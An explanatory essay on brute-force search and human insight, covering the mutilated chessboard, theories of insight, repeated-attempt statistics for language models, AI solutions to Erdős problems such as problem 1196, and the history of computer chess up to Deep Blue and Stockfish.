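# Brute-force search and human insight: what it shows when large-scale computation solves problems that people could not

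## What do "brute-force search" and "insight" mean?

Brute-force search is a way of solving a problem by trying many candidate answers, with little or no knowledge of which ones are promising. In its pure form, it tries all of them. By "insight", mathematicians usually mean an idea that recasts a problem so that a short argument solves it. Search is usually associated with machines and insight with people. Programs have used search since the 1950s in chess, logic and combinatorics (the mathematics of finite arrangements), and in 2026 AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. How much of that was brute force depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

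### How a search grows

The *search space* of a problem is the set of all candidates that a search could examine, such as moves in a game, colourings of a map or steps in a proof. Most searches build their candidates one choice at a time, so the space is shaped like a tree. The *branching factor*, b, is the number of options at each choice, and the *depth*, d, is the number of choices in a row. One choice gives b possibilities, two give b × b, and d choices give b^d.

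A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a typical position in the board game Go about 250.

| Choices in a row (d) | b = 2 | b = 35 (chess) | b = 250 (Go) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1,225 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 million | 3.9 billion |
| 8 | 256 | 2.3 trillion | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 6.0 × 10^28 |

A machine that examines a billion chess positions a second can search every sequence of eight moves (counting each player's moves separately) in under forty minutes. Searching ten moves ahead takes it a month, and twelve takes more than a century. A machine a thousand times as fast can search only about two moves further in the same time, because two extra moves multiply the work by 1,225.

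For this reason, people rarely search a large space by pure brute force. The eight queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with none attacking another, shows how much a little reasoning can shrink a search. There are about 4.4 billion ways to put eight queens on 64 squares. Since each column must hold exactly one queen, only 8^8, or about 16.8 million, need checking. A program that fills the columns in order, and backs up as soon as two queens attack each other, visits only 2,057 positions and still finds all 92 solutions. This is called *pruning*, and it loses no solutions because every branch the program cuts off provably contains none. Alpha–beta pruning, which chess programs use, is also safe.

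*Guided search* gives up some of that safety for speed. It uses rules written by experts, a function that scores partial candidates, or a model trained on earlier examples to choose what to try first and what to skip. A good guide lets the search reach depths that enumeration could not, but if the guide wrongly rules out the only branch containing the answer, the search misses it without any indication of the error.

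People call all of these methods "brute force," even chess programs that ignore most of the available moves. It is clearer to use the phrase only for trying many possibilities with little or no knowledge, and to say "guided search" when something directs which possibilities are tried.

### The mutilated chessboard

A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 has served for sixty years as a test of what search can and cannot do. Removing two diagonally opposite corners from an 8 × 8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover them.

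Suppose a program checks every way to choose positions for 31 dominoes. A domino has 112 possible positions on the full board (seven in each row and seven in each column) and 108 once the corners are removed. There are about 1.1 × 10^27 ways to choose 31 of those 108 positions, and in most of them some dominoes overlap. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 35 billion years.

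Diagonally opposite corners on the board have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, and no covering exists. The same argument proves that no larger board with an even side can be covered after the same cut.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, posed the puzzle as a challenge to proof programs in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* (1964). It is easy to state in the predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic, but McCarthy pointed out that the usual proof does not readily translate. The plain formalisation describes squares, adjacency and dominoes, but has no colours and no way to count. A program would have to go beyond these terms to find the short proof, and McCarthy conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for programs.

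Much later, McCarthy (1999) used the example in *Creative Solutions to Problems* to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge around it. The definition applies to the solution, regardless of who or what found it. It came out of an informal contest for the least creative proof, in which Shmuel Winograd of IBM offered one without colours. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must stick down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares there, so again an odd number stick down, and so on through all seven boundaries between rows. The total number of vertical dominoes is the sum of seven odd numbers, so it is odd. The same argument applied to columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total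 must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. McCarthy still judged this proof creative, and it is hard to disagree, since parity, like colour, is not part of the question.

The entries McCarthy did accept as "genuinely non-creative" came from programs. One, by Mark Stickel, worked on a formula with 256 true/false variables, one for each combination of a square and a direction in which a domino might point from it. An early run took 80.3 seconds, and a later one, on a 1990s desktop processor, took 5.3 seconds. Pruning removes nearly all of the 35 billion years, so that figure is a poor guide to how long a machine would take on the ordinary board.

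Larger boards are provably hard for many programs of this type, called SAT solvers. These programs rely on a rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". *Planar tautologies hard for resolution* (Dantchev and Riis, 2001) proves that any resolution proof for a board of side 2n has a length of at least 2 raised to a constant multiple of n. *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (Alekhnovich, 2004) also establishes exponential growth. These results apply even to the shortest possible proof, so a solver that never took a wrong turn would still have to produce an exponentially long one. In practice, no solver at the 2018 SAT Competition finished the two largest boards entered, the larger of which was 20 × 20, within 5,000 seconds.

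The problem became much easier with a stronger kind of proof step. In 2019, Heule, Kiesl and Biere's *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* used steps that make an assumption "without loss of generality", as mathematicians do. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, fill the same 2 × 2 block as two vertical dominoes side by side. Any covering that uses the horizontal pair can therefore be changed into one that uses the vertical pair, so the proof can forbid the horizontal pair everywhere. A second swap, which exchanges a horizontal domino with the two vertical ones beneath it, justifies another prohibition in the same way. On an n × n board, the number of steps needed to establish both prohibitions grows only like n³, and an ordinary solver quickly finishes the rest. For the 50 × 50 board, the whole proof had 91,665 steps and took about a second to produce.

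This argument does not use colour, and nobody set out to find it. Heule and colleagues had a modified solver that was not especially good at the puzzle, but its proofs contained some strikingly short clauses, which turned out on inspection to encode the swap. They concluded that computers need the means "to find their own short arguments", and that imitating human thought is the wrong aim. The episode only partly supports this, because although a machine produced the pattern, people noticed that it mattered and then wrote a special program to apply it across the whole board.

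The most recent progress uses the colouring argument again. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) generated proofs for boards larger than 1000 × 1000, whereas a standard solver needs over 65 million clauses for a 20 × 20 board. Their proofs sweep across the board column by column and keep a running total, modulo 3, in which each horizontal domino counts as 1 or 2. The value depends on whether the row and column numbers of the domino's left-hand square add up to an even or an odd number, which also determines the square's colour. Since 2 and −1 are the same modulo 3, the total is the count for one colour minus the count for the other. This is the schoolroom argument in a form that a solver can use, and the researchers encoded it by hand. General methods still struggle without such help. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a solver specialised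 for this one family of puzzles that solved three of five test instances, while the baseline solved two.

### Verifiers, Lean and agents

A *verifier* is a procedure that checks quickly and reliably whether a candidate is a solution. To check a claimed covering of a board with dominoes, it looks at each square once. If the claim is that no covering exists, the candidate is a proof, and the verifier checks its steps. Heule and colleagues converted their 50 × 50 proof into a more elementary format, which lengthened it to 18.8 million steps. They then trimmed it and ran it through a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. The final check took 28 minutes. Checking a proof can be harder than generating it, though. Bryant and colleagues could check their proofs only up to 420 × 420, well short of the largest they could generate.

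Software called a proof assistant does the same job for mathematics in general. Paulson (1996) used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the colouring proof, and concluded that most of the work was in choosing a good formalisation. *Lean* is a programming language and proof assistant. An author, human or machine, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a computer checks every step. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended, so somebody still has to read the statement.

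An *agent* is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text so that it can continue text and respond to it) working in a loop with tools. It might draft a proof in Lean, run the checker, read the error messages and try again. It might also write code to test a guess or search the literature. It can run alone or alongside thousands of copies. The loop is a search in which the model selects what to try next and the checker verifies the result.

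### Two senses of "insight"

The colouring of the board is an insight in the first sense, an idea that makes a short argument possible. Psychologists more often mean an event in somebody's mind. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* describes a solver who gets stuck and then suddenly realises how to go on. The idea can be present without this event. A student who reads the colouring proof in a textbook has the idea without having discovered it, and the swap argument was in a solver's output before anyone had an "aha!" moment about it.

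One long tradition holds that people also find such ideas by searching. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, nearly all of them worthless, and that a sense of mathematical beauty lets only the promising ones reach consciousness. Jacques Hadamard took up this account in a 1945 book, arguing that combining ideas is easy and that the mathematician's gift lies in choosing among them. Their evidence was mostly introspection. Poincaré remembered an important idea arriving as he stepped onto an omnibus, but he could not observe the discarded combinations and only inferred that they had existed.

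Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put the view into a form that a computer could run. In their 1972 theory, a problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and operators that turn one state into another. Solving it means searching the resulting space of states using rules of thumb. Their program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with the goal, then chose an operator that would reduce the difference. On puzzles such as river crossings, its sequences of moves sometimes closely matched those of human subjects.

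The Gestalt psychologists, among them Wolfgang Köhler, Karl Duncker and Max Wertheimer, had held since early in the twentieth century that insight is instead a *restructuring* of the problem. The solver sees its parts in new relations, and the solution is then more or less visible. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) studied matchstick puzzles. In one puzzle of this kind, the sticks spell out III + I = I, and moving one stick must make the equation true. People try rearranging the numerals and get stuck. The answer is to move the upright stick from the plus sign to the right-hand side, which gives III − I = II. To see this, one has to stop treating the plus sign as a single object. Knoblich and colleagues proposed that solvers get past an impasse by breaking up familiar units in this way and by dropping rules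 they had imposed on themselves.

Simon and Craig Kaplan applied the argument to the mutilated chessboard in 1990. They held that insight problems are ordinary search problems whose search space is huge or badly defined, so the solver must find the right rule of thumb for narrowing it. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* reports their finding that making the crucial features of the board more noticeable raised the share of people who solved it. One of their boards had the words "bread" and "butter" printed on alternate squares. The result fits the search view well, but a Gestalt psychologist could accept it too, since drawing attention to the colours might equally set off a restructuring.

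Both theories have a weakness. Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, complained that the Gestalt theory remains "inescapably vague" without a more rigorous analysis, because it identifies the moment at which everything falls into place but explains little of what happens in it. The search theory is precise when someone has already supplied the space to search. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, point out that the puzzles the General Problem Solver did well on have a usable representation in their wording, whereas in an insight problem the first representation that comes to mind cannot lead to a solution, and the whole difficulty is finding a better one. The chessboard problem does not fit this distinction neatly. Batchelder and Alexander count it among the few of their eighteen brainteasers that are strictly problems of moves, because laying dominoes one at a time is a well-defined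 search. That search takes very long, and a person who thinks of the colours no longer needs to do it.

A defender of Simon could reply that the solver is still searching, but now among ways of describing the board. That may well be right, but it is hard to test, because nobody has written down the space of descriptions that includes "colour the squares alternately" or said how much search it takes to get there from the puzzle as stated.

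## Why might a problem that defeated people be easy for a large search?

A mathematical problem can stay open for sixty years without being very hard. Most open problems get little attention, and the people who do work on one tend to begin in the same place. If thousands of people had tried a problem in thousands of different ways and failed, it would have to be hard, but that almost never happens. A machine that makes many varied attempts might therefore succeed where a few similar ones failed, even if none of its attempts is especially clever. The essay *Brute intelligence* presents this idea for general readers, comparing AI agents to a million scientists in a million laboratories, all working on the same thing.

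### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that people spend few hours on most open problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions. They were scattered across more than a thousand papers until Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the ones AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public record of AI's work on these problems, where he warns that their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never had serious study (The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports both caveats).

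People's attempts at a problem resemble one another because specialists have read the same papers, learned the same techniques, and told each other which approaches are hopeless. A hundred such attempts may cover little more ground than ten. A problem's reputation also keeps people from starting, and it seems to affect language models in a similar way. In December 2025, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, but that they got further when they made the problem sound easier than it was.

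Nobody has read all of mathematics, so a solution can depend on a tool that specialists in the problem do not use. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sometimes the solution is already in print. Barreto announced an AI solution to Erdős problem 333, and a few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

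Other solutions are long but need no new idea, only a large calculation or a great many cases. *Brute intelligence* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who expects AI to find any counterexample that is short and easy to state but "a pain" to search for. People can divide up such work. In the online Polymath Project, Tao looked for problems that would split into simpler parts for volunteers to tackle in parallel, but organising the volunteers was perhaps the biggest challenge, according to Quanta Magazine. Copies of a program are easier to organise. Still, few of the early AI successes can have been of this kind, because models could write proofs of only three or four pages as late as May 2026 (Castelvecchi, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, *Nature*).

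Finally, checking has to be quick, since a thousand attempts are no use if nobody can tell which one worked. Lean can check a proof quickly once somebody has written it as code. Checking a counterexample can also be quick, but *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, points out that the great majority of open problems require a general proof, not an object that a computer can test. A proof in ordinary prose has to be checked by an expert, and experts are scarcer than computing power.

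### The arithmetic

If each attempt independently solves the problem with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Attempts (N) | p = 1/1,000 | p = 1/1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If each attempt at a problem has a probability p = 1/1,000 of succeeding, ten people making one attempt each would all fail 99 times out of 100, but a thousand attempts would probably solve it. If p = 1/1,000,000, a thousand attempts would almost certainly fail. As a rule of thumb, 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of success and 3/p attempts give 95%.

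If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, no number of attempts helps. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that a language model that gives every possible text some probability would, in theory, solve every problem with unlimited attempts. In practice, p can be too small for repeated attempts to help. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of small open models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none of them. Ten thousand failures on a problem show only that p is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the problem might need a million attempts or might be one the model could never solve.

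The formula also doesn't hold if attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose that all of a model's attempts rest on one assumption, which has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and that each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding if the assumption is right. A single attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, as before. But a thousand attempts, or even a million, have only a 1% chance of producing a success, because they all fail if the assumption is wrong.

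Real attempts do share mistakes. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki compared eleven independent runs of one model on a problem in arithmetic geometry whose answer is a large whole number. All eleven began with the same three steps, which took 20–30% of their effort, and only one reached the right answer. Three of the others extrapolated from small cases and overshot by 6.4% to 6.8%. Someone who did not know the answer might well have taken their near-agreement as confirmation.

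### Experiments with repeated attempts

The chance of success also varies between problems, and this shapes what happens when researchers run a model many times on a whole set. Brown and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Their models are long obsolete, but the pattern was striking:

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
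| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, school competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

On the software task, repeated attempts raised a weaker model's score well above 43%, which was the best system's score at the time with a single attempt.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody has identified which one. Brown and colleagues measured it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and found that going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Nearly all the benefit of the extra attempts was lost when the researchers had to choose a final answer without a verifier to check it. With majority voting or a second model trained to score answers, the best improvement over the same range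 was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

By the formula above, the chance of failure on any one problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, k. In the coverage curves, the failure rate across a whole set of problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, k^(−b). In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) went back to the Pythia data on 128 mathematics problems and found that each problem did follow the exponential rule. The overall curve fell slowly because a minority of problems had a tiny p and remained unsolved long after the rest had been solved.

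If p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is 1/10 for every problem, ten attempts leave 35% unsolved and a hundred leave 0.003%. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% and a hundred leave 1%. The second set is easier on average, but it includes problems with p close to 0, and these make up most of what remains after many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 also follows a power law, p^(b−1). The smaller b is, the more problems are concentrated near p = 0. With b = 0.3, halving the number of unsolved problems takes ten times as many attempts.

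In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) derived a similar power law from a simple statistical model of memorisation. These results let researchers forecast how a model will perform with far more attempts than they can run. The forecast is less reliable for open problems, because the test sets were exercises with known solutions and the part of the curve that matters most depends on problems whose p is too small to measure.

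### Erdős problem 1196

On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave Erdős problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing the problem's history. The problem was a conjecture that Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had made in 1966. The model produced a proof from a single prompt after about 80 minutes of computation.

The problem concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each set gets a score, the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members n. The conjecture is that the upper limit on the score approaches 1 as the smallest member grows. The best earlier bound was about 1.399, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős as a doctoral student.

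*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reworks the proof into a clearer form. The new version uses chains of numbers in which each one divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain, so the probabilities that a randomly picked chain passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. It is therefore enough to find a way of picking chains that passes through every large n with a probability of about 1/(n log n), and this is the whole difficulty.

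Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. This introduces a bias towards numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. Tao, a co-author of the paper, shows in a blog post of the same title (2026) that a simple version of the method gives a bound of about 1.78 instead of 1. Lichtman's bound of 1.399 had removed part of this excess. The new chain chooses the divisor at random, going from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12 it goes to 4 with probability 0.44, and to 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each. This removes the bias and lowers the bound to 1, plus an error that shrinks as the numbers grow.

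The von Mangoldt function is standard in number theory, but nobody had thought to use it here. Tao told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had played because of "human aesthetics and convention", Castelvecchi reports. Specialists have not fully agreed on what the wrong turn was. In the discussion on Bloom's page for the problem, *Erdős Problem #1196*, one contributor blamed an early move to continuous mathematics. Another objected that Erdős's original argument was not continuous. The first then suggested that the older methods had tracked a number's size and largest prime factor, whereas the new ones use all its prime factors.

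One contributor to the same discussion suspected that the proof might have been luck, because thousands of copies of these models were working on Erdős problems and people mostly reported the successes. The contributor asked for repeat runs, and the research firm Arb Research supplied ten, in which it had told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet. Eight of the ten produced a proof, each in 38 to 67 minutes. Almost all of these proofs used random chains, though none emphasized the von Mangoldt version.

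So for this model p was about 0.8, far above 1/1,000, and a single attempt was usually enough. Problem 1196 is good evidence that human attempts can be alike and that a problem can be much easier than its record of failed attempts suggests, but poor evidence that solving such a problem takes a very large number of attempts. Luck may still have played a part in the choice of problem, since Price was trying Erdős problems regularly, and a list of hundreds is bound to contain some that suit the model.

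The model also did a good deal of searching within its single attempt. OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning shows it starting on random chains, dropping them halfway to look for counterexamples, and later coming back to them. One contributor called the process "quite chaotic", but added that mathematicians' early thoughts are probably much the same. The von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary, so we can't tell how the model came to it.

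Lichtman found the raw proof "quite poor", and experts had to work out what it meant. But it contained an insight in the mathematicians' sense. The same method settled another 1966 conjecture, problem 1217, and gave a shorter proof of the theorem from Lichtman's doctorate.

### Why Erdős problems suit the argument

Erdős problems often appear in lists of AI successes. They account for 14 of the 50 selected results in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of open problems that AI is reported to have settled. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. Many already have formal statements in Lean, so a computer can check an answer. Bloom's list, which held 565 solved and 652 open problems in August 2026, also gathers the problems in one place and clears up ambiguous wording, which makes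 it easier to run a model on hundreds of them.

The wide range of difficulty matters most. If p varies by several orders of magnitude, somebody who makes a fixed number of attempts at every problem will solve mainly the easy ones, without knowing in advance which those are. Tao told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that models are very good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit", a job that people find tedious, but that their successes are scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures". In January 2026 a database of attempts showed a success rate of one or two per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

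This makes the early successes a biased sample. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, states that "problem obscurity is not difficulty". Bloom long objected to using the list as a benchmark for this reason, but now makes an exception for the AI solutions of problems 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers.

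The supply of easy problems also runs out. Tao wrote in September 2026 that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Schaeffer's tail also implies that a model that does not improve will solve fewer problems on each pass with the same amount of computation, because earlier passes remove the problems with the largest p.

### The bitter lesson and the need for new concepts

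Models improve and computing gets cheaper. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods using computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps if the available computing power stays fixed. But that power grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and simpler methods that can use it then overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997.

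Problem 1196 fits the lesson fairly well, because a general-purpose language model found the proof. But Sutton's claim is about how to build AI programs, and he favours learning as well as search. GPT-5.4 Pro had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics before it started. The lesson also can't be used to estimate how much computation a particular problem needs. A thousandfold fall in the price of computation makes a large difference if p is one in a million, but almost none if p is one in 10^30.

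The rival view is that famous problems stay open because they need concepts that nobody has yet. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and its proof relies on theories developed long after Fermat. A million attempts with seventeenth-century tools would presumably have failed. The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, also counts against a crude version of the search argument. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic found it with one of the company's models, and Tao judged it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

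In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom compiled 68 especially hard and interesting Erdős problems, expecting that solutions would very probably contain important new ideas. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This makes it hard to maintain that a problem is beyond a machine's reach because it is known to be difficult. The result does not refute the view that such problems need new concepts, because the proofs may contain some. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

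The number of years a problem has been open is weak evidence either way, because what matters is how many different attempts people have made. Suppose that, before anyone tries, the chance p that an attempt succeeds is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After ten independent failures, the chance that at least one of the next thousand attempts succeeds is still 99%. After a thousand independent failures, it is 50%. These figures are too optimistic for mathematics because they assume that p is not zero, but they show how much the number of independent failures matters. If sixty years of work on problem 1196 nearly always began with the same opening move, it should count as only a handful of independent failures.

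## How did machines overtake people at chess, and how much of it was brute force?

Chess is a simpler case than open mathematics, because its rules fix the whole search space in advance. A machine with unlimited time could play perfectly without any ideas about the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, which gives about 10^120 lines of play. He calculated that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

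A practical program therefore has to stop well before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead. Shannon sketched an *evaluation function* for this. It gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available.

### Every move or only the plausible ones

Shannon described two ways to use such a function. A *Type A* program examines every line of play to a fixed depth and evaluates the positions it reaches. A *Type B* program examines only plausible moves and follows each line until the position is quiet, with no captures or checks pending.

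Shannon expected Type A programs, which search every move to a fixed depth, to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per position. The fixed depth also causes blunders. If the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's, White appears to be a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Type B programs avoid this, but because they search only selected moves, they may reject a winning sacrifice that looks bad at first.

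People clearly play in something like the Type B way. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In the experiment that Shannon quoted, a master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions. De Groot also found that grandmasters chose better moves than good club players without examining many more. Later studies found that stronger players do look somewhat further ahead, but the difference is tiny by a computer's standards. Shannon thought that masters were strong because they knew hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, which helped them pick the right lines to calculate.

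Most early programmers followed Shannon in preferring Type B, but programming a machine to examine every move was easier than programming it to choose reliably which moves to ignore. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type A programs overtook Type B programs in the 1970s, when computers became fast enough and programmers had better algorithms.

### Minimax and alpha–beta pruning

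Both types choose a move by *minimax*, which assumes that each side will play its best move. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program scores the nine resulting positions from White's point of view. (The last column matches an example of Shannon's, but the other scores are made up.)

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
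| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score in its row. White then chooses move A, which has the highest of these values. In a deeper tree, the program starts from the last positions and works back, taking the minimum when it is Black's turn and the maximum when it is White's.

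*Alpha–beta pruning* gives the same answer with less work. John McCarthy, who later set the mutilated chessboard as a challenge, thought of it in the 1950s. The program first scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less after B, which makes B worse than A, so the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +3, which doesn't rule C out, but the second scores −6, which does. The program has scored six positions instead of nine, but it would have had to score all nine if it had considered White's moves in the order B, C, A.

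The saving becomes enormous in a deep search. Eight half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) with 35 options each give 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, lines of play. To establish the value of the starting position, the program has to show that White can get at least that value and that Black can hold White to it. The first requires only one move for White at each turn but all 35 replies by Black, which makes 35^4 lines. The second requires the reverse, which makes another 35^4. The two sets share a single line, so the minimum is 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about three million. The exponent falls from 8 to 4, so a program that orders its moves perfectly can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort.

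Perfect ordering would require already knowing the best moves, so real programs use rules of thumb, such as trying captures first, or the move that looked best in a shallower search. Even a Type A program therefore benefits from knowledge of chess, but a bad ordering only slows it down.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The supercomputer had 30 nodes, each with 16 purpose-built chess chips, and examined about 200 million positions a second on average, according to design slides presented at Hot Chips, a conference on processors. The chips generated moves, evaluated positions and ran alpha–beta searches, while software on the main processors handled the rest of the search.

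At that speed, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, a typical time for a tournament move. That's about 800 million times as many as de Groot's master examined. With 35 moves per position, a search of every line would get less than seven half-moves deep before reaching that total. Yet Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it searched six to eight moves ahead for each side, or 12 to 16 half-moves, and 20 or more for each side in some lines. With perfect move ordering, alpha–beta pruning would reach about 13 half-moves by examining the same number of positions. This rough comparison suggests that about half of Deep Blue's depth came from pruning.

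Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human knowledge. Chip speed was "secondary" in the design slides, where the goal was to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus others to address the known weaknesses of computers. Hsu (1999) adds in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that speed was still important, but that a faster design seemed too risky in the time available. Grandmasters, notably Joel Benjamin, played practice games to expose weaknesses and helped choose a library of opening moves, so Deep Blue began its games with moves that people had worked out.

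Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Campbell attributes the improvement to the team roughly doubling the machine's speed and adding features to its chips so that they could recognise more patterns. Even with perfect move ordering, doubling the speed deepens the search by less than half a ply (a ply is one player's move). The added knowledge may therefore have mattered at least as much as the speed, although six games are too few to tell. Campbell expected a draw even before the final game.

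In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no immediate gain. Kasparov recalled in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he was stunned by such a human move. He later learned that the machine had calculated all the way to winning the pawn back, six moves on. Enough calculation had produced a move that a person would have made on judgement. Time reported Kasparov as saying that quantity had become quality. After losing the rematch, he alleged that people had intervened in the machine's play, and he was still angry about it two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?*.

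Kasparov (2010) gave a more dismissive verdict in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, writing that Deep Blue had won by "brute number-crunching force" and was only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock. This is a fair description of what the machine did during a game, but it leaves out the pruning and chess knowledge that made the calculation useful. Kasparov does briefly credit "the human wisdom of their programmers".

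### AlphaZero and the return of selective search

For the next twenty years the strongest programs kept to Deep Blue's basic design. By 2016 one of the best was Stockfish, an open-source program that used alpha–beta search and an evaluation function written and tuned by people. It also skipped some lines of play without a guarantee that this was safe. One such method was *null-move pruning*, in which the program searches a position as if the player to move had passed. If that player's position is still good enough to cut off the line, the program abandons the branch, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. The assumption fails in the rare positions where every legal move makes things worse. Stockfish was therefore already a guided search, somewhere between Shannon's two types.

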